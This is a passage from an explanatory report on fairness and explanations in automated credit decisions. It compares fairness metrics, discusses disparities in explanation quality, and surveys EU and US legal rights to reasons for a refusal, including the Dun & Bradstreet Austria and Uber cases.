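An attribution to sex answers the narrower question of whether the model's output changes with sex when everything else stays the same. An applicant who suspects that kind of discrimination should want to know this, but she shouldn't take it as an answer to a question about acceptance rates.

### One pair of rules and five definitions of fairness

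Demographic parity is one of many standards for outcomes. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used. To compare a few, suppose that all the full-time applicants and half of the part-timers (150 women and 50 men) would repay their loans. Suppose also that those 150 women are among the 200 with savings.

| Standard | What must be equal for women and men | Full-time rule (women / men) | With the exception for women (women / men) |
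|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share accepted | 40% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Conditional statistical parity | share accepted among people with the same hours | full-time 100% / 100%, part-time 0% / 0% | full-time 100% / 100%, part-time 67% / 0% |
| Equal opportunity | share accepted among those who would repay | 57% / 89% | 100% / 89% |
| Predictive equality | share accepted among those who would not repay | 0% / 0% | 33% / 0% |
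| Outcome test | share of accepted applicants who repay | 100% / 100% | 88% / 100% |

The full-time rule passes three of the five tests, while the rule with the exception passes only demographic parity. A lender can defend the full-time rule by citing conditional parity, a critic can object to it by citing equal opportunity, and both will have calculated correctly.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. In this example, 70% of the women and 90% of the men would repay. A lender that foresaw this perfectly and accepted only those people would satisfy equal opportunity, predictive equality and the outcome test, but would still have a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. Popoola and Sheppard cite the more general result that no imperfect model can satisfy all the main standards at once when groups differ in how often they repay.

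The standards also differ in what an examiner can check. The lender's records show whom it accepted and which of them repaid. They don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid, so checking equal opportunity or predictive equality requires an estimate of this, which the lender may be in the best position to influence.

### The value judgements in the question

Choosing between these standards means deciding which differences between people should count. Conditional parity treats working hours as a legitimate reason for a difference, which is easier to accept if people choose their hours freely. If many of the women work part-time because they cannot find affordable childcare, the rule adds refused loans to a disadvantage they already have. Deck and colleagues, drawing on work by Reuben Binns, point out that fairness through unawareness assumes that differences between groups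 come from personal choice and not from injustice.

People also disagree about whether it is fair to correct for past disadvantage, as the lender's exception for women does at the expense of part-time men. Someone who believes that a fair lender would ignore sex in a just society may object to the exception, while someone else may reply that society is not yet just and that ignoring sex preserves the injustice. Considering group membership can also improve accuracy. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admission tests, where the same score may mean different things depending on whether a student could afford coaching and a second attempt.

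Even "Would she have got the loan if she had been a man?" contains a value judgement. If everything except her sex stays the same, she still works part-time and the lender still refuses her. But 80% of the men in the example work full-time, so if she had lived her whole life as a man, she would probably have got the loan. Computer scientists use both versions of the question. Some philosophers doubt that either makes sense. They argue that facts such as part-time work are part of what it means, socially, to be a woman, rather than separable effects of being one.

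Experts usually decide how to assess fairness without asking anyone else. According to Luo and colleagues, they tend to pick one or two legally protected characteristics, a popular metric and a conventional threshold, such as a difference of no more than 10 points. The researchers asked 26 people without AI expertise to make these choices for a model trained on German credit data. The participants wanted to check fairness across many more characteristics than the law protects, matched different metrics to different characteristics, and set stricter thresholds than experts do. Some wanted to design their own metrics. However, they were imagining themselves as applicants, and real applicants with money at stake might choose differently.

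An earlier study by the same group examined what happens when such people disagree. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) explained eight metrics to 18 people, asked each to choose three favourites and give reasons, and then had them negotiate a common choice in teams. The lender's own staff may need the same exercise, since the study cites earlier work on loans in which data scientists preferred standards that compare groups, while lending experts cared more about treating similar individuals alike.

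### Publishing the choices

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose that providers publish these judgements. They object that a counterfactual explanation does not justify the lender's criteria. The woman learns that full-time work would have got her the loan, but not why the lender judges people by their hours. Such an explanation also misses discrimination through a correlated input, and can make a lender look unfair when it uses sex to make its predictions fairer.

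Under *design publicity*, the provider would disclose four things. For the lender with the full-time rule, they might read as follows:

- **The goals and constraints.** The lender wants to make a profit, and it wants to treat men and women fairly.
- **How it turned them into something measurable.** It counts a loan as profitable if the customer repays in full. It defines fairness as equal acceptance rates for men and women who work the same hours, because it regards hours as a sign of secure income.
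- **How well the system performs.** It publishes repayment rates, errors for men and women, and a description of the data it used to test the rule.
- **Whether it applies the system consistently.** It offers proof that every applicant faced the same rule, and announces any change to it.

The second item matters most because it gives people something specific to dispute. Anyone can object to a definition that excuses differences in hours, whereas almost nobody would object to "we treat men and women fairly". Loi and colleagues want the provider's claims to be specific enough for others to challenge, and don't expect them to persuade everyone. Their example is a football stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. If the supplier has to admit that it counts missing a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, security experts can dispute that judgment.

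Loi and colleagues go further and argue that if the goals are justified and the provider applies the system consistently, each decision is justified too, even the mistaken ones. They reason that predictions about people will sometimes be wrong, and that an exception for one person would be unfair to the rest. This is hard to accept for a woman who was refused a loan she would have repaid. She could agree that mistakes are unavoidable and still object that under the full-time rule they fall on 150 women and only 50 men. The proposal requires the lender to justify how errors fall on different groups, so she could at least raise that objection against the design.

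Design publicity serves the public, or a regulator acting for it, better than it serves one applicant, because she won't learn from it that the lender has the wrong hours on file. It also relies on the lender to describe its goals honestly, even though the lender may have to defend them in court. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) combines design publicity with African communitarian ethics, which centre on relationships with the affected community. It suggests that developers who want to keep their code secret could publish feature attributions, summaries of the training data and the reasons for their design. The attributions would need care, since a developer could present an attribution of zero to sex as reassurance.

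### What explanations can add to outcome statistics

Explanations can still be useful for fairness. A lender that wants to close the 40-point gap needs to know where it comes from, and acceptance rates do not show that.

Attributions can help if an examiner looks at many of them together. Under the full-time rule, the usual version of SHAP attributes plus 40 points to each full-time applicant's hours, which raises the chance of approval from the average of 60% to 100%. Each part-timer loses 60 points. The average attribution to hours is therefore minus 20 points for women and plus 20 for men, and the difference equals the 40-point gap in approval. The attributions to sex did not show this disparity, but comparing the attributions to hours between the sexes, which the lender could do in an afternoon, shows that hours produce all of it.

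It could then ask whether working hours predict repayment well enough to justify the rule. In the example, half of the part-timers would have repaid, so the lender is turning away 200 good customers, which would matter even to a lender with no concern for fairness. The attributions do not show why more women work part-time, or what would happen to the gap if the lender dropped the rule and people changed their behaviour.

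A cause may also apply to only a small part of the population. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) presents a method that searches for subgroups in which some factor explains a difference between two groups. In one dataset, the method found five such explanations, but none of the factors had a statistically significant effect on the population as a whole, so an analyst who looked only at overall averages would have missed all five. The search has to take shortcuts. In one comparison, only one of its five explanations was also in the best set found by an exhaustive search, so a different search might give the lender a rather different list of causes.

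Explanations may also reveal unfair reasoning behind equal outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard describe two hypothetical loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The lender accepts both, but its model penalises the first more heavily for debt and rewards the second more for income. If both then took on the same extra debt, the lender could reject the first applicant's next application and accept the second's. A record of acceptances would not show this risk. The model's scores might, if the lender disclosed them, but they would not show which facts the model weighed differently.

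Popoola and Sheppard define fair explanations by an invariance condition, which requires that among people with the same task-relevant facts, the mix of explanations not depend on protected group. Someone must still decide which facts are relevant, so the definition does not settle the disagreement about part-time work. The full-time rule passes if working hours are relevant, because men and women with the same hours get the same explanation. It fails if hours are a stand-in for sex, because 60% of women and only 20% of men are told that their hours counted against them.

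They also argue that no post-hoc method limited to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair, partly because providers can use explanations to give a false impression of fairness (*fairwashing*). An explanation that shows the same standard for men and women is much weaker evidence than one that shows different standards, which is a good reason to investigate.

A lender that finds a problem has to choose whether to repair the process or the outcomes. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) compares models trained to make the process fair, as measured by attributions, with models trained to equalise outcomes. Training for a fair process removed bias that the model had introduced or amplified, and also improved outcomes. Training for equal outcomes led models to favour the disadvantaged group to offset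 the advantage the data gave the other group. The lender's exception for part-time women is a crude version of the second approach.

### Explanations that serve one group better than another

An explanation can itself be unfair if it is less accurate for some people than for others. Suppose the lender publishes a surrogate model that matches its complicated model's decisions on 950 of the 1,000 applicants. The other 50 are all women whom the complicated model refused and the surrogate would accept. Fidelity is 95% overall, but 100% for men and 90% for women.

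These errors also make the gap in the lender's acceptance rates appear to be 30 points instead of 40, because the surrogate accepts 250 women, or 50%. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the surrogate's gap and the real one always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, where a wrong acceptance counts as plus one and a wrong refusal as minus one. If 25 of the 50 errors had been wrong acceptances and 25 wrong refusals, the surrogate would have shown the correct gap, though women would still have received the less reliable explanations. An examiner who sees a fidelity figure should ask for it by group, along with the number of wrong acceptances and wrong refusals in each.

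Balagopalan and colleagues measured how the fidelity of explanations differed across groups in data on income, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. The largest difference was for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, where LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was about 21 points below the average. Many other differences were below 2 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

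SHAP showed no gap between groups when it used every input, because its attributions then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer inputs. If a lender's letters have room for only two or four reasons, shortening the explanation may reduce its accuracy more for one group than for another.

Making the model fairer only partly reduces the differences in how faithful its explanations are. After the researchers retrained two neural networks to reduce their demographic parity gaps, most differences in fidelity shrank but did not disappear. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language processing, where a better classifier still had a substantial gap in how well its explanations matched human reasons. Training the model to suppress demographic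 information and follow those reasons narrowed the gap.

Disparities in explanation quality come partly from the data. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) created artificial populations so they could change one thing at a time. LIME's explanations became more unequal when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the same fact predicted different results for the two groups, and when the model lacked an important input. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also found disparities more likely with complex, non-linear models. A lender whose past customers included few low-income women may therefore explain its refusals of such women badly, even if nobody intended it.

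The explanation methods can contribute too. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five small language models and measured how faithful, stable and simple the explanations were. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she", and a set of criminal records turned into text. Of 5,040 combinations, 72% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts. Differences remained common when they trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentences.

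Those figures probably overstate the problem for lending. In half of the main tests, the model's task was to identify gender itself, and disparities were less common in the criminal records, where gender mattered less. The researchers counted 55% of combinations as having a considerable difference, but that includes effects statisticians conventionally call small. Sometimes the male texts got the better explanations and sometimes the female ones.

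Researchers are now extending these measurements to large language models that write justifications for decisions. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking a model to justify a decision, then to justify the opposite decision in the same case, and measuring how much the text changes. If it changes a lot for men and hardly at all for women, women are getting more generic justifications.

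Equally accurate explanations can differ in usefulness. Every applicant refused under the full-time rule could receive the same correct advice, to work full-time. A man who works part-time by choice may be able to follow it next month, while a woman caring for a small child may not be able to for years. Researchers can compare how hard the advice is for different groups to follow, if they can agree on how to measure the difficulty of a change in someone's life. Popoola and Sheppard found no existing metric for whether different groups are equally able to understand an explanation and act on it.

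## What the law entitles a person to be told

Once a lender has settled who will receive its explanation and which question about fairness to answer, it has to check the result against the law. In the European Union, a refused applicant can demand an account of how a system used her data. In the United States, she can demand the main reasons for the refusal. These are the rules most likely to matter to her:

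| Rule | Applies when | Who must answer | What she can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | software alone makes a decision that seriously affects her | the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use her data | her data, an explanation of the procedure, and usually a human review | trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case |
| EU consumer credit law | the credit check involves automated processing | the lender | an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision | does not cover mortgages |
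| EU AI Act, Article 86 | someone decides on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output | the deployer | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | fills gaps left by other EU law, and its start date is open to dispute |
| US credit law | a lender refuses credit | the lender | the specific principal reasons | no account of how or why a factor counted |

### Decisions made by software alone

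The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

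Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, for decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her. She does not have to give a reason for asking. The lender normally has a month to reply and cannot charge her. Articles 13 and 14 also require the lender to give information about the logic without being asked, usually in its privacy notice.

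Under European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, a lender cannot avoid these requirements merely by having a loan officer press the final button. The person who reviews the result must have the authority and competence to change it, and an officer who only passes on the score does not meet that test.

Companies might also have avoided the duty to explain by splitting the work, with a credit agency calculating a score and a bank making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely prevented this in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The agency can therefore owe the applicant an explanation too.

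### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. It had told her little about the calculation itself except that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

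That ruling was final, but the agency gave her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had been told enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

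There was good reason to check, because the information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. "Equal weighting" therefore does not seem to describe the calculation that led to the refusal.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The provider must explain even if its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close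 to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency had really produced two conflicting results, it would also have to explain the difference.

The word "actually" is probably the most useful part of the judgment for an applicant. A surrogate model's rules are not the ones the lender applied, even if its results match those of the lender's real model in 95% of cases. For an applicant in the other 5%, those rules seem unlikely to satisfy the Court. The judgment does not mention surrogates, LIME or SHAP, so this is an inference.

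The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if CK can verify it herself, and the Court of Justice did not adopt that requirement. A different part of Article 15 lets her check that her own data are correct, but she will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether the explanation is true.

CK also had to wait, and more than five years after her first victory, her case went back to Vienna. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

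### When the lender claims a trade secret

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and is kept secret by reasonable precautions. The weights in a credit model could well qualify.

A lender used to be able to decide for itself that an explanation would reveal too much, and refuse to give it. Since the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment, a provider that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the competent regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed case by case. It also repeated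 that this weighing should not end in a refusal to tell the person anything.

To comply, a lender therefore needs to prepare an explanation that the applicant can read and a separate, fuller record that it could show a regulator in confidence, including its reasons for withholding each item from the applicant.

The judgment does not say when the lender must hand over the secret material. If the lender sends an answer with little detail and cites trade secrets, nothing may happen unless the applicant complains, and most people refused a small loan will not spend years pursuing a complaint.

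### Decisions in which a person takes part

Many lenders use a model to advise a loan officer, who makes the actual decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover these cases, but two newer laws apply more broadly.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. For an ordinary consumer loan, these are probably the first rights to use.

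The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a right to an explanation that extends beyond credit. Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so it may add little for consumer loans.

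The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, though it is hard to be certain. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not mention it. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general date still applies to provisions without dates of their own.

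A lender could reasonably argue that the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule classifying systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could reasonably answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed the right if they had wanted to.

For systems already in use, the amended Article 111 may matter more. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new date only if the systems later undergo significant changes in design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private lender that installed its model in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged could therefore argue that it will never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The postponed sections also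 contain the deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, so an applicant might have a right to ask about a system even though nobody has to tell her it exists.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. These requirements apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

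A lender's reasons for denying credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. It is not enough to tell applicants that they did not reach the minimum score or to cite the lender's internal policies. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant would find a factor odd. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

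The commentary also lets the lender omit how or why a factor counted against her. The lender could list "account balance" without saying that $4,000 was too little or that $14,000 would have been enough. The notice rule has no exception for trade secrets, perhaps because a lender can comply without revealing many.

If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

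The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if the real reason was different. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should check its status first. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on either circular.

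Some states have tried to go further. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law would have required deployers to explain how an AI system contributed to an adverse decision, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. Summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date, so the current statute is a safer source for a lender in Colorado.

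### Finding out whom to ask

These rights are useful only if the applicant knows who made the decision. On 7 October 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ruled on a complaint from a woman who had applied for a BancoPosta loan through Poste Italiane, the Italian post office. But the lender was Deutsche Bank.

Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, describes two decisions that resulted from a complaint by a woman who worked for Poste. She complained that when the bank refused her credit, it entered her existing debts and net income in a platform her colleagues could see. According to the bank, applicants receive only the final outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit analysis.

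Agreements between Poste Italiane and Deutsche Bank described each company as processing data on the other's behalf. The Garante found that the companies were independent controllers, so each should have named the other in its privacy notice. Poste's notice never named Deutsche Bank, according to *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026). The Garante fined Poste 48,000 euros and Deutsche Bank 33,000.

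In this case, the Garante did not find that software had made the decision, and it did not rule on whether the applicant had received adequate reasons. But an applicant who writes to the wrong company will get no explanation, however strong her rights against the company that made the decision. Lenders that sell through shops, brokers or apps should state in the refusal who made the decision and give an address for requests.

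### Being told and being able to contest

A right to contest a decision obliges someone to reconsider it, while a right to be told requires only that the applicant has the information. According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of explaining an automated decision is to let people express their view of it and contest it.

American credit law entitles a rejected applicant to little more than the reasons for the decision. She can dispute errors in her credit report, complain to a regulator or sue for discrimination, but the lender does not have to reconsider her application if her file is correct. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides a right to an explanation without a right to a review.

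The information a loan applicant needs depends on what she wants to contest. If she thinks her balance was recorded wrongly, her own data may be enough. If she thinks the lender misapplied its rule, she also needs the rule. Thornhill gives the example of a person who accepts her figures but objects to the lender's ceiling on existing debts. She needs the lender's justification for the ceiling, and perhaps evidence of whom it excludes. Being told "you have too many commitments" gives her neither. Article 22 gives her the right to contest the decision but does not say when an objection should succeed. A reviewer who only confirms that the model applied the ceiling correctly has not addressed her objection to the ceiling itself.

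An explanation also cannot make a decision lawful if software should not have made it alone. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically shutting drivers out of their accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent ones for low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

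The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about EUR 825 million for unlawful automated decision-making, and also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The violations occurred between 2018 and 2022 and Uber has since stopped them, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published in October by the EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB). Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

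The same authority had fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The comparison is rough because fines depend on many things, but the far larger penalty came in the case that concerned the decisions as well as the information. A lender should therefore check whether it may automate a refusal before it works out how to explain one.

### The dispute over the right to an explanation

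For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right. The regulation mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not itself binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) therefore argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that people could demand only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. The 2025 judgment largely adopted the second view, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both the mechanism and the result.

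Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the right can benefit people. They say an explanation should help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result. They recommend counterfactuals because people can understand them without training and a lender can provide them without publishing its model, which avoids most arguments about trade secrets.

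The lender's counterfactual about 14,000 dollars shows the rejected applicant what to change, but it helps her contest the refusal mainly if she already had that much and the lender's record was wrong.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) are more sceptical, and warn that a right to explanation may only look like a remedy. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it, and a person who examines her own case is unlikely to discover a harm to a whole group. Edwards and Veale would put more effort into certification and into duties that do not depend on individual complaints, such as assessing a system's impact before anyone uses it.

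CK's case supports much of this. She needed two rounds of litigation and a court-appointed expert to pursue an explanation of one refused phone contract. But her case also revealed a conflict between what the agency told her and what it had apparently told the phone company, and it changed the law for everyone else. In the Uber case, a human rights association brought complaints from 171 French drivers, which ended up before regulators who could examine the system. The right seems to work best when people use it together, or when an organisation uses it on their behalf. Edwards and Veale's objection is strongest against lawmakers who offer the right in place of supervision.

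### What the rules leave to the lender

All these laws direct the explanation to the person affected, and several specify a need it should serve. EU law links the explanation to contesting the decision. American credit law makes that link less directly, although lawmakers hoped that requiring creditors to give reasons would discourage discrimination and help people correct mistakes.

No right to an explanation entitles the refused woman to the lender's acceptance rates for men and women. Two EU provisions have made it somewhat easier for others to look for a gap between those rates, but neither requires the lender to publish anything. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Bodies that enforce equality law can also request documents held by the authorities that supervise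 AI systems.

In the United States, how easily people can detect lending disparities by sex or race depends on the type of loan. Most mortgage lenders have to report their decisions along with applicants' sex and race, and the government publishes much of the data, so anyone can calculate the disparities. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids the lender to ask about sex or race, which makes it harder to discriminate openly but also makes disparities harder to notice.

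The rules also leave the lender considerable freedom to choose among true explanations. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022, on legal and technical grounds, that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the aims of EU transparency law when the provider's interests conflict with the recipient's. The 2025 judgment addresses part of their objection by requiring the explanation to describe what the system actually did. But one refusal can have several correct counterfactuals, and the judgment does not specify which the applicant should get.

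American law is unusually explicit about this freedom. The commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to select the principal reasons in more than one way. For example, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just passed. On the simple scorecard, the refused woman has 30 points for income and 10 for her balance. Suppose all applicants average 35 and 23. She is 5 points behind on income and 13 behind on her balance, so the main reason is her balance. If people who only just passed average 44 and 18, she is 14 points behind them on income and 8 behind on her balance, so the main reason is her income. The lender can use either method and does not have to say in the notice which one it used.

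## How the developer's choices determine what others can learn

The comparison group is one of several choices that shape a refusal letter. Before the applicant applied, a developer chose the inputs and the type of model, and someone chose a method for explaining its decisions. Most of these choices have ordinary motives such as cost, accuracy or habit. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, cite research showing that most developers pick the final explanation by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. A provider can also choose an explanation to mislead, but even honest choices limit what the applicant learns.

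| Choice | Example | What the applicant can't tell from her letter |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the account balance on one day | whether a fact that the lender never recorded would have helped her |
| Type of model | a scorecard or something more complicated | whether an equally accurate model would have produced other reasons |
| Explanation method | LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual | which reason another method would have put first |
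| Settings | how much income counts as equal to a year of work | whether the "smallest" change is the smallest for her |
| Reference dataset | all applicants, or only those who narrowly qualified | whom the lender compared her with |
| How much to show | two reasons out of 20 | which other facts counted, and which she should leave alone |

### The inputs

An explanation can include only information the model receives. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a disease from facts such as age and blood pressure. An explanation may point to age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. Similarly, the refused woman's letter cannot mention the deposit she had just paid on a flat, so she will not learn whether it would have made a difference.

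Missing inputs can also mislead the professionals who use a score. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but the seriousness of the current crime does not seem to be one of them. Judges are supposed to consider seriousness themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. A form this long is also likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error, and a short list of the main reasons for a score will rarely help anyone find it.

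The way a developer divides information into inputs can change the order of the reasons in an explanation. Suppose income takes 10 points off an applicant's score and her account balance takes off 6. If the developer splits income into two inputs with equal influence, annual salary and monthly pay, each takes off 5, and the account balance becomes the main reason.

Developers can prevent this by grouping related inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats a customer's credit limit, her balance and the share of the limit she uses as one block, because any two of them determine the third. But if the block is the main reason for a decision against her, she still doesn't know whether her balance is too high or her limit too low.

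### The type of model

Two models with similar accuracy and nearly the same predictions can still produce different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict how diabetes would progress in a year. The regression was right 71% of the time and the forest 74%, and they agreed on 94% of their predictions. Yet SHAP gave different attributions for a patient for whom both models made the same prediction.

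Counterfactuals also depend on the model. The researchers used German credit data, with 20 facts about each borrower, to train a logistic regression and a gradient-boosted model, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Their accuracy was 74% and 76%. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under the gradient-boosted model also worked under the logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. So one lender may be able to tell an applicant that a single change is enough, while another lender with an equally good model cannot.

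Some of this disagreement is appropriate, since models that use facts differently should have different explanations. But many explanation methods also test a model on combinations of facts that hardly ever occur, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. A model can be very accurate for real people and still give almost any output for such combinations, so its explanations may partly reflect accidents of how it was built.

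An attribution does not show whether a model predicts well. Bordt and colleagues trained one cancer classifier on the correct labels and another on random ones. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but it was hard to tell their SHAP explanations apart. A plausible list of reasons therefore gives a refused loan applicant little evidence that the lender's model can predict repayment.

### The explanation method

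In another test, Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a single prediction by a gradient-boosted model. The model used 12 facts from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and was right 87% of the time. A version of SHAP designed for tree models attributed a large share of the prediction to age. DiCE, which is based on counterfactuals, attributed the largest share to capital gains. LIME and a second version of SHAP each produced a different set of attributions.

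These methods measure different things, so their results need not agree, and the researchers say this is their point. For a complicated model, no mathematical fact settles which measurement should be called the reason for a decision. Tests can rule out a method whose results don't depend on the model, but they can't show which of two reasonable methods is correct.

Choosing a counterfactual method still leaves many possible explanations. In the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset with 14 facts about each person. One method changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 entries, including sex. A fourth found no counterfactual.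 By switching methods, a provider could have included any of the 14 facts in the explanation.

The methods also share a limitation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes counterfactuals that give sufficient reasons from those that give necessary ones, and shows that nearly all existing tools produce a single family of sufficient reasons. Roughly, an applicant learns one set of changes that would be enough to change the decision, but not which changes are necessary.

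### The settings

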